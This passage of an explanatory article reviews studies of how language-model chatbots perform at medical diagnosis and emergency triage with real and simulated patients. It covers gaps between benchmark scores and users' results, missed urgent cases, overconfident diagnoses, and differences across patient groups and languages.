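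The team read 30 conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants without a language model as for those with one. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, and both tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

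These results are a warning about chatbots that let the user direct the conversation, but they may not apply to current ones. The models date from 2024, and someone reading a script may leave out a detail that a person in pain would mention. However, the participants had all the relevant facts in front of them, and real patients often do not.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted the problem. For one, they selected 236 MedQA exam questions on the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

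When language models replaced the human participants as patients, they identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. The scenarios that were hard for simulated users also differed from those that were hard for real users. Simulated patients, the standard tool of interactive benchmarks, can therefore be misleading about both how well a system works and where it fails.

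### What a simulated case supplies

The most impressive results still come from simulated cases. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO solved more of these cases than general physicians did. Both worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

These results show that a model can combine evidence very well once it has been collected. But a simulated case usually starts from a finished investigation, and its writers have already decided which findings matter and put them into medical terms. A system that orders the right test can get the result within seconds, and the simulated patient always remembers when the pain began.

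The man with the burning chest can't supply a heart tracing or an endoscopy from home, and he may answer a question about regurgitation by describing his dinner. His illness may also go away before anyone identifies it, leaving no reliable diagnosis to compare with the model's. A high score on simulated cases and AMIE's 56% therefore measure different abilities, so the gap between them does not show which system is better.

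### Missed emergencies

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, although mistaking a stroke for a migraine is far worse than the reverse. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*. They gave models the transcripts of 1,057 real conversations between nurses and patients at three South Korean emergency departments. The models judged how urgent each case was, without asking questions or diagnosing, and the study compared their judgments with the triage nurse's decision.

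Of these patients, 72.0% were urgent, so a program that called everyone urgent would have been right 72.0% of the time. The best model was right 73.8% of the time. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Urgent patients missed (of 761) | Non-urgent patients called urgent (of 296) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everyone urgent | 72.0% | 0 | 296 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 244 | 33 |
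| Gemini 2.5 Flash with guidance and examples | 73.5% | 82 | 198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 69 | 227 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.6% | 142 | 169 |

The most accurate model missed almost a third of the urgent patients. Adding three examples and an instruction to lean towards urgency when in doubt cut the number of missed patients by two-thirds. Accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital comparing only accuracy would not have noticed the improvement.

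Lee and colleagues examined the cases where the three best models all made the same mistake. The models often overrated minor injuries when the patient mentioned pain, bleeding or a blow to the head. They underrated patients who played down their symptoms, and patients whom another clinic had referred for a reason that never came up in the conversation. Part of the problem is that a nurse can see the patient and may know about the referral, but a transcript leaves this information out.

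The study cannot show how often models miss the most dangerous emergencies, because it excluded patients in the two most urgent categories. Asking them for consent could have delayed their treatment. The other clinical studies have similar gaps. At the Boston clinic, staff had already redirected patients who needed emergency care before AMIE spoke to anyone. Physicians watched all 100 completed conversations and never had to stop one, but even without that screening, zero stops in 100 conversations would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. In one case the supervising physician asked further questions to rule out an emergency, and in another explained when to seek emergency care.

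In the vestibular study, two specialists reviewed the model's 36 errors and judged 30 to be low-risk. The model never mistook a life-threatening cause for a harmless one, but the clinics saw very few patients with such causes. Two errors involved conditions that need prompt or specific treatment. In one case, the model diagnosed sudden hearing loss as Ménière disease, and in the other, it diagnosed an abnormal opening in the inner ear as positional vertigo.

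Bean and colleagues included emergencies in their study. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants without a language model were about 1.6 times as likely as those with one to name one of the serious conditions on the doctors' list.

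### Confident wrong answers

A wrong diagnosis does less harm if it is marked as uncertain. AMIE's internal estimates were little help with this, because they became more certain by a similar amount during the conversation whether the final list of diagnoses was right or wrong. A system that stops asking questions once such confidence passes a threshold, as DiagnosisGPT does, could therefore end some interviews with a wrong diagnosis.

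The instructions can make this worse. DeepSeek-R1 gave a definite diagnosis to each of the dizzy patients whom specialists could not diagnose with certainty, but its instructions had told it to give one. Letting the model answer "undetermined" would show whether it can recognise such patients. Users may also not correct for false confidence. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

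### Differences between patients

SymptomAI's top-5 accuracy varied widely by type of illness, from 60% for hormonal, metabolic and kidney disorders to 90% for mental health. But each of these groups had only about 75 people, so the 60% figure has a margin of error of 11 points. In the survey the order was reversed, with 81% for the first group and 77% for mental health. Digestive illnesses were among the hardest to diagnose in both sets of results, at 61% and 68%.

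Accuracy was slightly higher for older people, women and people with advanced degrees. The team suggests that experience with illness helps people describe it. People who rated their own medical knowledge highly did no better than others. The survey included a question about ethnicity, but the published comparisons do not cover it.

Many of the people most likely to have trouble with a chatbot were not in the trials. The Boston study required patients to have a computer and English as their primary language, and it excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but only 39% of the participants gave their age as 50 or older. The physicians who supervised the conversations noted that older patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to report.

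Agreement in the vestibular study also varied between hospitals, from 63% at one centre to 89% at another. Much of this variation came from the mix of diseases, since the lowest-scoring centre had no patients with positional vertigo. But the model also recognised only nine of the 18 patients with persistent dizziness at that centre, compared with all eight at the hospital that coordinated the study. The numbers are small, and differences in how specialists diagnose the condition could explain part of the gap.

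The effect of language on diagnosis remains largely untested in real patients. DeepSeek-R1 worked in Mandarin, and Lee and colleagues used the Korean transcripts without translation, so models can do useful work in both languages. But neither study compared the same patients' accounts in two languages. GPT-4o did slightly worse on the synthetic DDXPlus cases in Chinese than in English, but those cases had none of the dialect, spelling mistakes or half-finished sentences of a real message. Professional translations of the Korean conversations would allow a direct comparison, because the nurses' decisions would be the same for both versions.
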